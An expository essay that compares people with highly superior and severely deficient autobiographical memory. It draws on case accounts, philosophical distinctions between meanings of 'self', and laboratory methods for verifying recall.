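# Highly superior and severely deficient autobiographical memory as evidence on memory and selfhood

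## The two conditions and the claim that memory makes the self

Autobiographical memory is a person's memory of their own life, both events and facts. Most people keep some vivid scenes and a larger stock of facts, and forget most ordinary days. Two small groups differ sharply from this pattern. People with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) can say what they did on nearly any date since late childhood, without using memory techniques. People with severely deficient autobiographical memory (SDAM) have never been able to relive events from their past, although they are otherwise healthy and learn facts normally. Both groups interest psychologists who study how memory works, and they also bear on the older philosophical question of whether a person needs to remember past experiences to have a self.

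A person with HSAM who hears an ordinary date, such as 14 October 1997, will usually say that it was a Tuesday and describe something that happened to them that day, perhaps a late bus or lunch with a cousin. They will often add an item from the news. The Random Dates Quiz, a standard test for HSAM, uses dates like this. According to *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Talbot, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the quiz gives one point each for a specific personal event, the day of the week and a public event that the tester can verify. Anyone who scores above 65 percent counts as having HSAM.

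A person with SDAM who hears the same date cannot relive any scene from that day. They may still work out a good deal about it, for instance that they had an office job that autumn and so probably spent the Tuesday at work. *Lifelong impairment in episodic re-experiencing* (Conti, Teghil and colleagues, 2023) describes a 53-year-old woman, DR, who searches her past in roughly this way, starting from a period of her life and using personal facts to move from one event to another.

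Most people would also struggle to recall a particular Tuesday in 1997. In the study by Talbot and colleagues, all twenty members of the comparison group said they could not recall large numbers of days from their dates. DR differs because she has the same trouble with a holiday, even when people close to her offer reminders. Susie McKinnon, the first person researchers identified as having SDAM, had a stock reply of "Not really" as a child when anyone asked whether she remembered an event, according to Global News' *Living with SDAM means living without memories*. Recall of random dates therefore distinguishes people with HSAM from everyone else, while SDAM becomes apparent when people are asked about events that most others can relive.

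### Names and numbers

The modern literature on HSAM began in 2006, when Parker, Cahill and McGaugh published a report on a woman under the pseudonym AJ. They proposed the name hyperthymestic syndrome, from a Greek word for remembering (UC Irvine, *Scientific Reports on Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*). Researchers later preferred HSAM because it specifies the kind of memory involved, according to a systematic review by Talbot, Convertino and colleagues (*Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, 2024). People with HSAM tend to perform unremarkably on standard neuropsychological tests and common laboratory tasks (Cleary, Okada and colleagues, *A case of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, 2026). Memory athletes are a separate group who train themselves in deliberate techniques, such as placing items along an imagined route.

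The phrase "nearly any date" describes the typical case and is not a strict requirement. *Teen Discovered With a Memory More Powerful Than 99.9% of The Population* (Cockerill, 2026) describes a 16-year-old, KCL, who said he could recall detailed events from about half of the days since August 2022. Researchers still classed him as having HSAM based on his test results.

Everyone agrees that HSAM is rare, but counts of known cases vary. The 2024 review gives almost one hundred people since AJ, and Cockerill gives fewer than 100 in all. Axios' *People living on the two extremes of memory* gives about 120, and The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives 60. These figures include only people who came to researchers' attention, so they are minimums and give little indication of how many others exist. Some psychologists suspect that HSAM is more common than the counts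 suggest. One woman with HSAM had thought her kind of recall was normal, and a person who thinks that has no reason to contact a laboratory.

*Severely deficient autobiographical memory (SDAM) in healthy adults* (Palombo, Alain and colleagues, 2015) named the condition and described three people who had it. In the University of Toronto's *Living in the third person*, a researcher compared their situation to having lived the past in the third person. The impairment is lifelong, unlike amnesia after an injury or illness, and it largely spares the ability to learn facts. *Fragments of Self* (Salim, Dickson and Collings, 2026) describes one such case, a 60-year-old military veteran who scored 95 out of 100 on a general cognitive test but knew his own past mainly from what family and friends had told him. A brain scan showed a foreign body, probably an air-gun pellet, beneath his right eye socket,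 and he could not remember how it got there.

No firm figure exists for how many people have SDAM. Salim and colleagues say the literature contains only a few cases and that clinicians presumably miss others. Axios reports that thousands of people who took an online memory survey by Brian Levine, one of the psychologists who named the condition, say they have it. That number can't be used as a prevalence rate, because people who already suspect something unusual about their memory are more likely to take such a survey, and a self-rating is a weaker basis for a diagnosis than an interview and tests. On the other hand, many people with SDAM don't find out until adulthood that others remember differently.

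Conti and colleagues treat HSAM and SDAM as the two ends of one continuum, and the review *Individual Differences in Autobiographical Memory* (2018) likewise places them at the extremes of a "remembering" dimension. The 2015 study left open whether SDAM is the low end of normal variation or something different in kind, as The Psychologist reported. Another reason for caution about a single scale is that the Random Dates Quiz measures how many days a person can recall and how well they can date them, whereas the definition of SDAM depends on whether a person can relive anything. Someone could in principle recall a great many days but relive each of them no more intensely than other people do.

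### Reliving a wedding and knowing about it

Suppose a woman remembers her wedding in June 2004. She feels her shoes pinch again and sees her brother drop the ring, just as she saw it from the registrar's table. This is episodic memory, the memory of a particular event. It usually comes with re-experiencing, the sense of living the event again from one's own point of view. *A Theory of Autobiographical Memory* (Klein, German and colleagues, 2004) divides episodic memory into knowledge of the event and an awareness that the event belongs to one's own past.

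The same woman may also know that she married in June 2004, that forty guests came and that her brother dropped the ring, without reliving any of it. This is personal semantic memory, the knowledge of facts about oneself and one's life. Klein and colleagues compare it to knowing that apples are edible. The psychologist Endel Tulving called the awareness involved in reliving an event "autonoetic" and the awareness involved in knowing a fact "noetic".

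The dropped ring appears in both versions, so a correct answer about it does not show whether she relived the moment or learned of it from a photograph or her brother's story. A person with SDAM can therefore give an accurate account of their own wedding. The two kinds of memory are also less distinct than the example suggests. Conti and colleagues point to "experience-near" personal facts, such as taking the train to a certain workplace every day, which are tied to a time and place but do not record any single event.

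An involuntary memory is one that comes to mind without any attempt to recall it, as when the smell of lilies brings back the registrar's table while the woman is thinking about something else. People with HSAM often say their memories come to them this way.

Aphantasia is the absence or near absence of voluntary mental imagery, and it overlaps with SDAM. *The role of subjective interoception in autobiographical deficits in aphantasia* (Monzel, Nagai and Silvanto, 2025) cites a participant with aphantasia who had almost no memory of important events, including a wedding. It also cites a survey in which over 30 percent of people with aphantasia rated their autobiographical memory as bad, compared with less than 10 percent of a comparison group. One researcher has proposed that SDAM is the most severe form of aphantasia. The survey gives that idea only modest support, since most people with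 aphantasia did not choose the lowest description of their memory, and the two conditions are defined by different abilities.

### Four meanings of "self"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* avoids the word "self" altogether because people often use it without any clear meaning. At least four meanings of the word matter in this debate, and the woman who married in 2004 can illustrate each of them.

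Her self-concept is what she believes about her own traits, roles and values, such as that she is stubborn, is a wife and a nurse, and cares about keeping promises. Her sense of self-continuity is her belief or feeling, when she looks at the wedding photograph, that she is the bride. Her narrative identity is her life story, in which the wedding might mark the end of a restless decade and the start of the life she expects to go on living. Numerical identity concerns whether she and the bride are in fact one and the same person, whatever she feels or believes. This is the sense that matters when someone asks whether she is still bound by the promise the bride made.

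In everyday speech, people can talk about one of the four without meaning the others. A man who says he is no longer the person he was at twenty usually means that his character has changed or that his younger self feels like a stranger, not that somebody else was alive in his place.

The episodic necessity claim is that no one can have or keep a self without episodic memory. The claim changes with the meaning of "self", and so does the evidence that would count against it.

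| Meaning of "self" | What the claim then says | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-concept | No one can know their own traits, roles and values without recalling events from their life | A person without episodic memory who describes their own character accurately |
| Sense of self-continuity | No one can believe or feel that they are the person who lived an earlier part of their life without reliving some of it | A person who cannot relive the past and still takes their younger self to be themselves |
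| Narrative identity | No one can connect past, present and expected future in a life story without remembered scenes | A person who builds a coherent life story from facts alone |
| Numerical identity | A person who loses all episodic memory no longer exists, even if the body lives on | A good argument that the same person survives the loss |

The last row differs from the others because no questionnaire or memory test can settle it. If a man with total amnesia insists that he is the same person as before, that is evidence about his sense of self-continuity, but it doesn't establish whether he is right.

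The best-known sources of the claim are philosophical. According to Klein and colleagues' summary, John Locke held in 1690 that a person's identity reaches as far back as the person can remember. Grice (1941), in *Personal Identity*, also based identity on memory, but he allowed a chain of overlapping memories to connect an old man to a boyhood he has forgotten. Both were defending a view about numerical identity, which is often not what psychologists who cite them are discussing.

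Klein and colleagues argue that without the ability to relive earlier events, a person could not represent past and present states as belonging to one identity. Conti and colleagues make the looser claim that autobiographical memory allows people to develop and maintain the continuity of the self. Autobiographical memory includes facts as well as events, and people with SDAM know facts about their own lives. Their cases can therefore be evidence against the first claim without being evidence against the second.

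The words "have or keep" also cover two claims, that a person needs episodic memory to form a self and that a person needs it to keep one. An adult who loses episodic memory through brain damage had years to form a self with its help, so such a case can only test the second claim. SDAM is lifelong, so it comes closer to testing the first.

### What an extreme case can prove

Psychologists use "dissociation" for a case in which one capacity is present while another that normally accompanies it is missing or badly impaired. The claim that a self in one of the four senses needs episodic memory means that nobody has a self in that sense without episodic memory. One person who does is enough to refute the claim, so the small number of well-studied people with SDAM is less of a handicap here than it looks.

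It is hard to establish that someone has a self but cannot relive her past. The ability to relive it has to be missing, not just weak. If a woman can relive three moments from her whole life, a defender of the claim can reply that three are enough. She also has to have a self in the sense under discussion, and someone has to have measured it. DR has a master's degree, an independent working life and satisfying relationships. It would be strange if she had no self-concept, but those facts do not show how accurate her self-concept is or whether her childhood feels like her own.

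When a person lacks both episodic memory and a sense of time, the case alone does not show whether one loss caused the other. Klein and colleagues describe D.B., a man with brain damage after a cardiac arrest, who could not recall a single personal experience. He did not know his age or the current year, and he could not imagine his own future. Klein and colleagues think that damage to his sense of time caused him to lose his episodic memory. They concede that cases like his would also fit if the memory loss had damaged the sense of time. A single injury could also have harmed both abilities separately.

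HSAM cannot refute the claim that a self needs episodic memory, since people with HSAM have plenty of it. It can test the separate claim that remembering more of one's life strengthens the self, for example by giving a person a richer self-concept or a firmer sense of being the same person over time. If people with HSAM turned out to be ordinary in these respects, that would count against this second claim, but a self could still need some episodic memory. A small amount might be essential and the rest make no difference, just as a little vitamin C prevents scurvy and a large dose does not prevent it any better.

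A positive result would also need careful interpretation. In one group study covered by the 2024 review, people with HSAM had obsessive-symptom scores indistinguishable from those of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If such a group also reported an unusually strong tie to their past selves, their habit of going over the past might explain it just as well as the amount they remember. Separating the two explanations requires comparing groups, because one person with HSAM may differ from other people in many ways. Eight of the review's twenty studies describe a single person, and the largest HSAM sample is 33 people. Samples of that size can reveal a large difference between groups but will often miss a modest one.

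## How people at each extreme live and describe their lives

Memoirs, interviews and a few case reports are the main sources on what it is like for people with either condition to hold a job, stay married or get over an argument. Questionnaires and memory tests give little idea of this. The accounts cover a handful of people, several of whom have told their stories many times.

### People who recall nearly every day

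Jill Price, the woman the 2006 report called AJ, spent her early childhood in New York and New Jersey. In 1974, when she was eight, her father's television job took the family to Los Angeles. Price dreaded the move. McRobbie (2019) writes in *Total Recall* that she tried to memorise the life she was about to leave, making lists, taking pictures and keeping every ticket stub. Price says her "brain snapped" that summer. By 1980, when she was fourteen, she could recall almost every day.

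In June 2000, aged 34, Price emailed James McGaugh, a memory researcher at the University of California, Irvine, and asked for help. She wrote that whenever she saw a date on television, she went back to that day, and that the remembering was "non-stop, uncontrollable, and totally exhausting". She later published a memoir, *The Woman Who Can't Forget*, part of which appears in VPM's *Excerpt* (2008). In it she compares her memory to a machine that shuffles at random through home movies of her whole life. When Price was growing up, her mother told her not to dwell on things so much. She answered that she wasn't dwelling and that the memories simply came, but eventually she stopped trying to explain.

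Her working life was fairly ordinary. *Total Recall* (Marcus, 2009), a cognitive psychologist's account of two days with her, describes a busy and very organised school administrator. When McRobbie met her, she was 51 and working as a freelance script supervisor for film and television. Her memory for things outside her own life is no better than average. According to Scientific American's *The Discovery of Super Memories*, she writes to-do lists and has trouble remembering which key fits which lock.

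Price has lived with her parents for most of her adult life. At 37 she married Jim, whom she had met in an online chat room. She told Goodnow (2008), a reporter for the Seattle Post-Intelligencer, that he balanced her and "got" her. He died of a stroke in 2005, two years after the wedding, at 42.

Rebecca Sharrock, who lives in Brisbane, learned about HSAM from a television programme in 2011. Dutton (2018), in *‘She's afflicted by these memories… they flood her’*, writes that she couldn't understand why the reporters were so amazed by the people in it. She told RNZ's *Life with a highly superior autobiographical memory* (2024) that doctors had already diagnosed her with autism at 15 and obsessive-compulsive disorder at 16. She can say what was happening on any date since 1 January 2004, the day she got her first calendar. She gives public talks and memorises the scripts in case she gets tongue-tied.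 Her autobiography, *My Life as a Puzzle*, had been published by September 2024, when RNZ's *Rebecca Sharrock* (2024) covered it. In *Rebecca's Blogs*, she describes travelling to Toronto with her family in 2023 for the screening of a documentary about them.

Sharrock also reports memories from long before 2004, including one of her first birthday, when she got a Minnie Mouse toy whose face frightened her so much that she threw it out of her cot. Special Kids Company's *Torn between an extraordinary memory HSAM and autism* dates her first memory to when she was twelve days old, lying in her crib and looking up at her mother. A dated photograph can confirm that a scene like this took place, but not that she remembers it, since she may have built the memory from the photograph. People with HSAM are about as prone to false memories as anyone else, so the vividness of the scene doesn't prove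 that she remembers it either.

TL, a French student who was 17 when researchers described her in 2025, gives a much calmer account. She says she keeps the memories of her life in an imagined "white room" with a very low ceiling, filed in binders by theme and date. She scans the binders when she wants to find a family holiday or a childhood object (Paris Brain Institute, *Mental Time Travel*, 2025). Facts from school belong to what she calls "black memory", which carries no particular emotion. Even her soft toys have imaginary labels recording who gave her each one and when. As a child she would mention going back to an event to check a detail, and other children accused her of lying (Dolan, *Teenager with hyperthymesia exhibits extraordinary mental time travel abilities*, 2025). She did not tell her family about it until she was 16.

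Most published descriptions of HSAM stress how little control people have over their memories. *For a teen with a rare memory condition, the past constantly hijacks the present* (Dolan, 2026) describes a teenage boy whose memories arrive in a flood he cannot stop. TL, by contrast, appears to enter and leave her past when she chooses, but she is a less secure example of HSAM than Price because the researchers did not check her recall of public events or her accuracy with dates over many years. She scored very highly on two tests of how richly people describe events from their own lives, but those tests don't establish that she can recall nearly every day. She also says that some of her memories may come from photographs, family stories or dreams.

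### People who cannot relive their past

WIRED's *The Strange Case of the Woman Who Can't Remember Her Past* (2016) describes a visit to Susie McKinnon near Olympia, Washington, when she was about 60 and worked for the state as a retirement specialist. She and her husband, Eric Green, had met as coworkers at an Illinois hospital, married in 1981, and taken up cruises in middle age. Their house was full of souvenirs, but McKinnon could not remember buying any of them. She could not remember any moment of any holiday either, and assumed rather than recalled that the Cayman Islands had been hot.

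She also sang in a choir and had no trouble learning words and melodies. She knew she had sung a solo three months earlier, but only Green could describe her walking onto the stage. When she played a recording for the reporter, she giggled at the tremble in her voice, as though she were hearing the performance for the first time.

Until 1977 McKinnon believed everyone's memory worked like hers. She thought people who told detailed childhood stories were embellishing them, because that was what she did. Then a friend who was training as a physician's assistant tried out a memory test on her and was disturbed by her answers. McKinnon let the matter rest until 2004, when she read that Endel Tulving, the psychologist who distinguished episodic from semantic memory, expected researchers to find healthy people with no episodic memory. She was too intimidated to write to Tulving, so in 2006 she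 emailed his colleague Brian Levine. She described herself as extremely stable, with a very satisfying life.

Sadie Dingfelder, a journalist who has SDAM, objects to the idea that it is a disorder. She can tell many stories about her life, but remembering them feels like recalling something she has read. She writes in *Severely Deficient Autobiographical Memory (SDAM)* that she soon forgets the weather, the clothes and the date. In *SDAM and Big Picture Thinking*, she fondly recalls working with her friend Melissa, who has HSAM, in a college course on Japanese cinema. Dingfelder would come up with a vague idea for a thesis, and Melissa would supply the details to support it.

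The 60-year-old veteran whom Salim and colleagues described in 2026 was referred to a memory clinic after he came into conflict with people around him and began to fear that he was developing dementia. The clinicians ruled out dementia. They found no problems in his daily functioning, no change in his behaviour, no symptoms of a mood disorder, and no intrusive memories or avoidance, which might have suggested trauma. His memories of events were sparse and lacked vividness, particularly the older ones.

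McKinnon had a long marriage and a steady job, and the veteran managed his daily life without difficulty. Both were more capable than people often expect someone with severe memory loss to be. Unlike patients with amnesia after a brain injury, they have had a lifetime to get used to how their memory works.

### Grief and old quarrels

Price says that time does not dull painful events for her. In a 2008 Der Spiegel article by Samiha Shafy, excerpted in *A woman who never forgets anything*, she said that she has no distance from the past and that a memory brings back exactly the emotion she felt at the time. She told Goodnow that she was still crying five or ten times a day three years after Jim's death. Nearly a decade after that, she told McRobbie that she had felt paralysed since the day he died and feared wasting another ten years.

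Sharrock describes something similar. When a bad childhood memory comes back, she reasons about it as an adult but feels it as the child she was at the time. She told Dutton that this leaves her anxious and confused. Physical pain can return as well, according to Special Kids Company. Memories come in flashes when she lies in the dark, so she sleeps with a light on and the radio or television playing.

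TL uses her imagined building to keep such feelings at a distance. She keeps the memory of her grandfather's death in a chest inside the white room. She goes to a room of pack ice when she is angry, and to an empty one to pace and think through her problems. Another room, filled with soldiers, appeared when her father left to join the army, and she associates it with guilt. Nautilus' *Why This 17-Year-Old Girl Can't Forget* (2025) reports that recalling her past mostly does not upset her. If that is right, a person can relive events with unusual intensity without being overwhelmed by the painful ones.

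Pleasant memories come back strongly too. Bob Petrella, a comedian and television producer with HSAM, told McRobbie about sitting on the roof of a local newspaper office at 16, listening to a battle of the bands in the street below. Recalling it still made him happy. Even Price gets what she calls the "warm-fuzzies" on the anniversary of her first date.

McKinnon knows about the worst moments of her marriage without feeling them again. In 1986, when she and Green lived in Arizona, a group of white men attacked Green, who is black, while he was out fishing. He came home with welts on his head. She fetched ice, and they both cried. Decades later she could state these facts but could only imagine having been frightened, while Green still feels the fear when he remembers the attack.

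She also forgets arguments quickly and cannot hold a grudge, and she jokes that this may be why her marriage has lasted. Forgetting a quarrel may help a couple move on, but SDAM may not always make people easier to live with. Someone who forgets what was said, or a day that mattered to a friend, could cause offence. The veteran sought help because of conflicts with other people, though Salim and colleagues do not say whether his memory had anything to do with them.

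### Diaries, photographs and other people

Price, who has HSAM, keeps careful records of her life, and McKinnon, who can't relive her past, does not, which is the opposite of what one might expect. Price has written more than 50,000 pages of diary, in notebooks, on index cards and on the wallpaper of her childhood bedroom. When her parents sold the house in 2003, she cut out that piece of wallpaper with a razor blade and took it with her. Marcus also lists 2,000 videotapes and every stuffed animal she had ever been given among the things she kept.

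Price says she doesn't reread the diaries. Writing a day down makes it feel real and calms the swirl of memories, so she seems to write mainly for relief. Marcus gives the diaries a larger role. He thinks Price remembers her life so well because she thinks about it almost constantly, and returning to an event strengthens the memory. When he put this to her, she protested that she had never sought any of it out, then said quietly, "I have OCD of my memories."

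McKinnon once tried keeping a journal to preserve her experiences but gave it up after two or three days. She worried that if she became obsessed with recording every moment, she would not experience any of them. She felt the same about filming the start of a cruise with a borrowed video camera. A WIRED reporter found no family photographs on the couple's walls or refrigerator, only a few albums in an upstairs office.

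McKinnon relies on records and on other people. She has memorised the funny stories about her wedding day with the help of the album, and Green fills in scenes she doesn't remember. While she and the reporter were looking through the album, Green mentioned a close friend who had been at the wedding. McKinnon had not known the friend was there. The friend took the pictures, so she appears in none of them.

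Most people could make that mistake, but someone with ordinary memory might still picture the friend holding the camera. McKinnon depends on the album and on what Green tells her. The veteran depends on family and friends in the same way, and if they misremember or omit something, he is unlikely to notice. This kind of knowledge is still enough for many purposes. McKinnon can laugh along with the wedding stories and talk with Green about their travels, even though she is repeating facts while he remembers scenes.

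### What they say about who they are

Price makes the strongest claim about memory and the self. She writes in the extract VPM published that other people's memories help them construct a sense of self, but "my memory is my sense of self". She thinks most people forget a great deal, select from what is left and keep revising the resulting story, which she says she has not been able to do. Instead, she feels that all her earlier selves are still inside her, nested like Russian dolls, whether she likes them or not.

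In the terms introduced earlier, Price reports a very strong sense of self-continuity and a weak narrative identity. The first is easy to believe, but her claim to have no story of herself is harder to accept as it stands, because she tells one in her interviews and memoir. The move to Los Angeles divides her life in two, the email to McGaugh is a turning point, and marriage brings happiness that a sudden death ends. She had a co-writer for the book, and she describes cutting out the mass of daily events as strange and sometimes mind-boggling. She also says that it gave her more clarity about what had shaped her. Selecting from her life seems to have been unusually hard for her, but not impossible. Petrella did it for fun when he turned 50, compiling the "Book of Bob", which gives his most memorable day for each date in the calendar.

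Price's memory also leads her to wonder often who she might have become and what her life would be like now if she had chosen differently. Everyone comes to forks in the road, she told McRobbie, but most people do not remember every one. Sharrock feels more connected to her past than to her future and has to base any plan on what has happened before.

McKinnon also gives a clear account of herself. She is, in the WIRED reporter's words, bashful, curious and funny, and she knows very well who she is. She grew up Catholic but decided that religion wasn't for her. She is white and married a black man despite her conservative father's disapproval. These choices reveal a good deal about her values, and she can cite them even though she can't relive making any of them.

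Her sense of self-continuity is more complicated. In a school yearbook photograph from 1972, she has a pixie cut and a delicate face, and she knows that the girl is her. But when she isn't looking at the picture, she feels that she has always been the white-haired 60-year-old she is now. Looking at her wedding photographs feels like watching someone else's wedding. She believes that she is the bride but does not feel that she was there.

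Dingfelder says that she remembers fewer events than other people but that what she does remember fits together well. In *SDAM and Big Picture Thinking*, she suggests that a person with HSAM might list every injury she has ever had and fail to notice that she gets hurt unusually often. Dingfelder would forget the individual sprained ankles and remember that she is clumsy. She links the idea to published research on the benefits of forgetting, but her injury example is invented, and Price fits it badly because she has kept the details and also drawn general conclusions about herself, such as that she hates change and would have liked to live and die in the house where she was born.

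Testimony of this kind is good evidence that a person can describe her character, because giving it requires that ability. If McKinnon truly cannot relive any event, her account shows that someone can have a recognisable life and a developed self-concept without doing so. Levine's team partly checked her inability to relive events by collecting stories about her from her husband, a friend, her mother and her brother. She could not recall the events even with prompting. The accuracy of her self-description has had less scrutiny.

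### Who comes forward

Nearly everyone in these accounts came to researchers because of something they had noticed about their memory. Price was exhausted by hers, McKinnon had recognised herself in an article, and the veteran feared dementia. But Petrella had thought of his memory as something like having red hair, and he contacted the Irvine researchers only after a friend suggested it.

After the American programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on HSAM in December 2010, McGaugh found over 600 emails waiting, most from people who thought that they or someone they knew had it. UCI News reported that the team had assessed more than 500 possible cases and confirmed 33, with another 37 strong candidates still to be tested. Hundreds of people wrote to Levine after the 2015 paper on SDAM, and he told WIRED that testing might confirm only a dozen or so. His estimate suggests that Dingfelder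 is too generous in telling readers who think they have SDAM that they probably do, although some people who would fail a strict test may still relive very little.

Journalists and researchers also select whom they write about. Price appeared on American television twice in one day, but few journalists would have written a long profile of someone with a similar memory who felt fine about it. Scientific case reports can be just as unrepresentative. *Total recall* (Jarrett, 2012) notes that the next person described in the scientific literature after Price was HK, a blind man of 20, but his case can't be used to estimate how many people with HSAM are blind.

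The same caution applies to distress. When researchers at Irvine asked the eleven participants in a 2012 study whether their memory was a burden, most said it was not. Michael Yassa, who directs the university's memory centre, told Dutton that the majority of his participants considered it a blessing. McGaugh had said in 2008 that the first three people identified after Price were less anxious than she was. These reports conflict with Nautilus's statement that people with HSAM almost uniformly find their memories intrusive and distressing. The participants were volunteers, and people who enjoy their memory may be more willing to spend a day demonstrating it. But they are better evidence about the group than Price is, and their accounts suggest that she is unusual.

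In their 2024 review of HSAM research, Talbot, Convertino and colleagues remarked that no participant was consistently employed, but that remark rests on a few single-case reports and does not describe HSAM in general. Petrella and Brad Williams, a Wisconsin radio announcer, were among the first people the Irvine team confirmed, and the group that appeared on *60 Minutes* included the actress Marilu Henner. Yassa says many of his participants do well in jobs that involve dealing with people, such as media and communications. HSAM may help in such work, since it must be useful to remember what a colleague said three years ago. It might equally be that people in these jobs are more likely to answer a call from a television programme.

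### Causes of distress and calm

Price blames her memory for much of her unhappiness, and she may be right, but she has had other reasons to be unhappy. She lost a home she loved when she was eight, her mother put her under severe pressure about food and weight, and her husband died suddenly at 42. Many people with ordinary memories would still be grieving three years after a death like that. Neither Price nor anyone else can compare her grief with what it would have been if she had forgotten more.

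The cause could also run in the other direction. Craig Stark, another researcher at Irvine, has suggested that someone anxious about losing memories might keep going over them and so retain them. This fits Price, who was trying to hold on to New Jersey before her memory became exceptional. Similarly, Petrella says that when he was seven, he loved playing a game with a friend, but when they tried it again the next day they were bored within minutes. He realised that nothing stays the same and decided he had to remember things before they changed. He grew up to enjoy his memory, so a childhood fear of losing the past does not by itself explain Price's distress. McGaugh is wary of both stories because people may have come up with them afterwards to explain an ability they already had.

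Sharrock's earlier diagnoses of autism and obsessive-compulsive disorder make the question harder still. She writes on her blog that unpredictable events have made her anxious since the beginning of her life, and that both broken schedules and flashbacks unsettle her. Both conditions can involve this kind of anxiety. Her memory may make it worse by bringing back every earlier time something went wrong, but her testimony can't show how anxious she would be without it.

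TL's case offers hope that people with HSAM could learn to manage their memories. Her imagined rooms might be what keeps her calm, but she may have been calm to begin with, or her memory may be less relentless than Price's. Her age also matters, because Price says that the flood of memories grew as she got older and had more days to remember, and Price was twice TL's age when she asked for help. The researchers who studied TL say they do not know the effects of ageing.

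McKinnon's contentment is no easier to explain. Not reliving the attack on her husband has presumably spared her some pain. She also has a happy marriage, good friends and, by her own description, a stable temperament, any of which could make a person content.

None of these people seems eager to change. Price told Goodnow that she would never trade her memory for the "foggy, splotchy" kind that others have, and the thought of losing it horrified her. The veteran declined psychological treatment and other support when the clinicians discussed them with him. He wanted to understand his condition but not to change the way he lived. Their answers show how attached people can become to the memory they have, but they are weaker evidence about which kind of memory makes for a better life, because neither of them has lived as an adult with any other.

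## Laboratory studies of people who recall nearly every day

A vivid account of a particular day may still be wrong, so researchers who study HSAM put much of their effort into checking answers. They have established that the ability is real but narrower than most people would expect. The evidence comes from a small number of papers. In a 2024 review, Talbot and colleagues screened more than 11,000 search results and kept twenty papers, eight of them about a single person. They rated the methods of fourteen papers as excellent and six as moderate. The studies had measured such different things that the reviewers could not combine the results into one overall estimate.

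The twenty papers also cover fewer people than their sample sizes suggest. The same eight participants appear in three of the brain-imaging papers, and two others, BB and RS, each appear in two papers. The reviewers could not determine how many participants were men and how many were women, because the papers often do not make clear who had taken part before. Two studies that agree may therefore have tested some of the same people, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

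### How researchers check the answers

LePort, Mattfeld and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral and neuroanatomical investigation of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, gave two quizzes by telephone to people who claimed to have HSAM, and most later studies use the same quizzes. The first, the Public Events Quiz, has thirty questions. Half name an event from the person's lifetime, such as Jimmy Carter winning the Nobel Peace Prize, and ask for its date, while the other half give a date and ask what happened. Every question also asks for the day of the week. The pass mark is 50 percent, and thirty people with ordinary memories averaged about 13 percent. Of the 115 people who claimed to have HSAM, only about forty passed. Many of the others did no better than the comparison group, so people's belief that they have an exceptional memory is poor evidence that they do.

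Those who passed went on to the 10 Dates Quiz, also called the Random Dates Quiz. A computer picks ten dates between the year the person turned fifteen and the present, and for each one the person names a public event that happened within a month of it. Thirty-six people took this quiz, and 31 reached the pass mark of 65 percent. Eleven of those 31 then came to the laboratory. Their average scores were far above those of thirteen people with ordinary memories.

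| Part of the 10 Dates Quiz | People with HSAM | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | 97% | 14.6% |
| Public event | 87% | 1.5% |
| Personal event | 71% | 8.5% |
| Total | 85% | 8.2% |

Random guesses at a weekday are right one time in seven on average, or about 14 percent of the time, so the comparison group was probably guessing.

The pass mark applies only to the total, so someone who got every weekday and every public event right would score 67 percent and pass without recalling a single personal event. The eleven clearly recalled personal events, and they were not simply calculating weekdays, because all but one of them struggled with dates outside their lifetimes. But an interest in dates helps on the quiz. All eleven knew that the calendar repeats every 28 years, and on average they rated the importance of their knowledge of dates in daily life at 8.3 out of 10. A person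 who remembered just as many days but paid no attention to dates would probably fail, and nobody knows how many such people there are.

The quiz also suits adults better than teenagers. Participants in the papers Talbot and colleagues reviewed were aged 19 to 80. The oldest, GC, passed at 75 and again at 80, and his score on public events was about 12 percent better the second time. KCL, the 16-year-old whose recall covered about half of the days since August 2022, had less than two years of dates that the standard quiz could use. A 13-year-old reported in 2026 had none. A test for someone that young has to use dates from childhood, when the ability may only just be developing. The eleven people in the 2012 study said they first noticed the ability at about age ten and a half.

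Researchers usually can't check the personal events that people report in the quiz. For a stricter test, LePort and colleagues asked the eleven participants about five events that tend to leave records: their first days at elementary school and university, their eighteenth birthday, their last college exam and their first home after leaving their parents. The participants did not know beforehand which events would come up. The researchers then checked their answers against college transcripts, letters, photographs, diaries and calendars that the participants provided, and against weather records, maps and news reports. Ten of the eleven made no errors in the details the researchers could check, and the other made one error in 33. On average they gave 34 checkable details, and the comparison group gave 11. The researchers counted all of the comparison group's details as correct without checking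 them, so the real gap may be larger.

This is good evidence of accuracy, but it covers only part of what the participants said. They gave 145 details each on average, and the researchers could check about a quarter. Much of the rest concerned conversations, thoughts and feelings. An eighteenth birthday is also easier to remember correctly than an ordinary Tuesday, because people photograph it and retell it more. But diaries do not explain the results, since only three of the eleven participants had ever kept one.

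Researchers can also check a memory by asking about it twice. Mazzoni, Clark and colleagues, in *Brain activation in highly superior autobiographical memory*, studied BB, a 20-year-old British student who had given detailed memories for 88 percent of 500 dates. Three months after an earlier test, they put him in a brain scanner and showed him fifty dates he had remembered and fifty he had not. He reported a memory for 43 of the dates he had remembered before and 15 of those he had not. The days a person with HSAM can recall therefore seem to vary somewhat from one session to the next, as they would for anyone else.

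### An advantage that appears after the first week

*Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory* (LePort, Stark and colleagues, 2016) examined how recall changes as memories age. The researchers telephoned 30 people with HSAM and 20 people with ordinary memories and asked about each day of the past week, then about the same seven dates one year and ten years earlier. Participants had two minutes for each date. A month later, the researchers called again without warning and asked about the week before the first call. Two scorers counted the details specific to the day in question. For example, "I took my brother to the dentist in the morning" contains three: the brother, the dentist and the morning.

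People with HSAM and the comparison group gave similar numbers of details about the past week. For days a month, a year and ten years back, people with HSAM gave on average about 14 to 18 more details per date. Only half of the comparison group recalled enough about the month-old days for the researchers to analyse the kinds of details they gave, and the group recalled almost nothing about the older dates. What the comparison group remembered after a month was mostly the gist of the day, while people with HSAM still mentioned minor details.

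People with HSAM also forget, giving roughly 15 fewer details about each day after a month than after a week. These figures suggest that they forget more slowly and less than others do, although Talbot and colleagues describe them in their review as "unable to forget" personal experiences.

LePort and colleagues conclude that people with HSAM take in their experiences much as other people do but retain them better. The evidence for better retention is strong, but the evidence that they take in no more than others is weaker. Nearly everyone in both groups reached the two-minute limit when describing the past week, so the limit could have hidden a difference. The researchers therefore retested five people from each group without a limit, asking about the previous day and a day six days back. They found no reliable difference, but a comparison this small could easily miss one.

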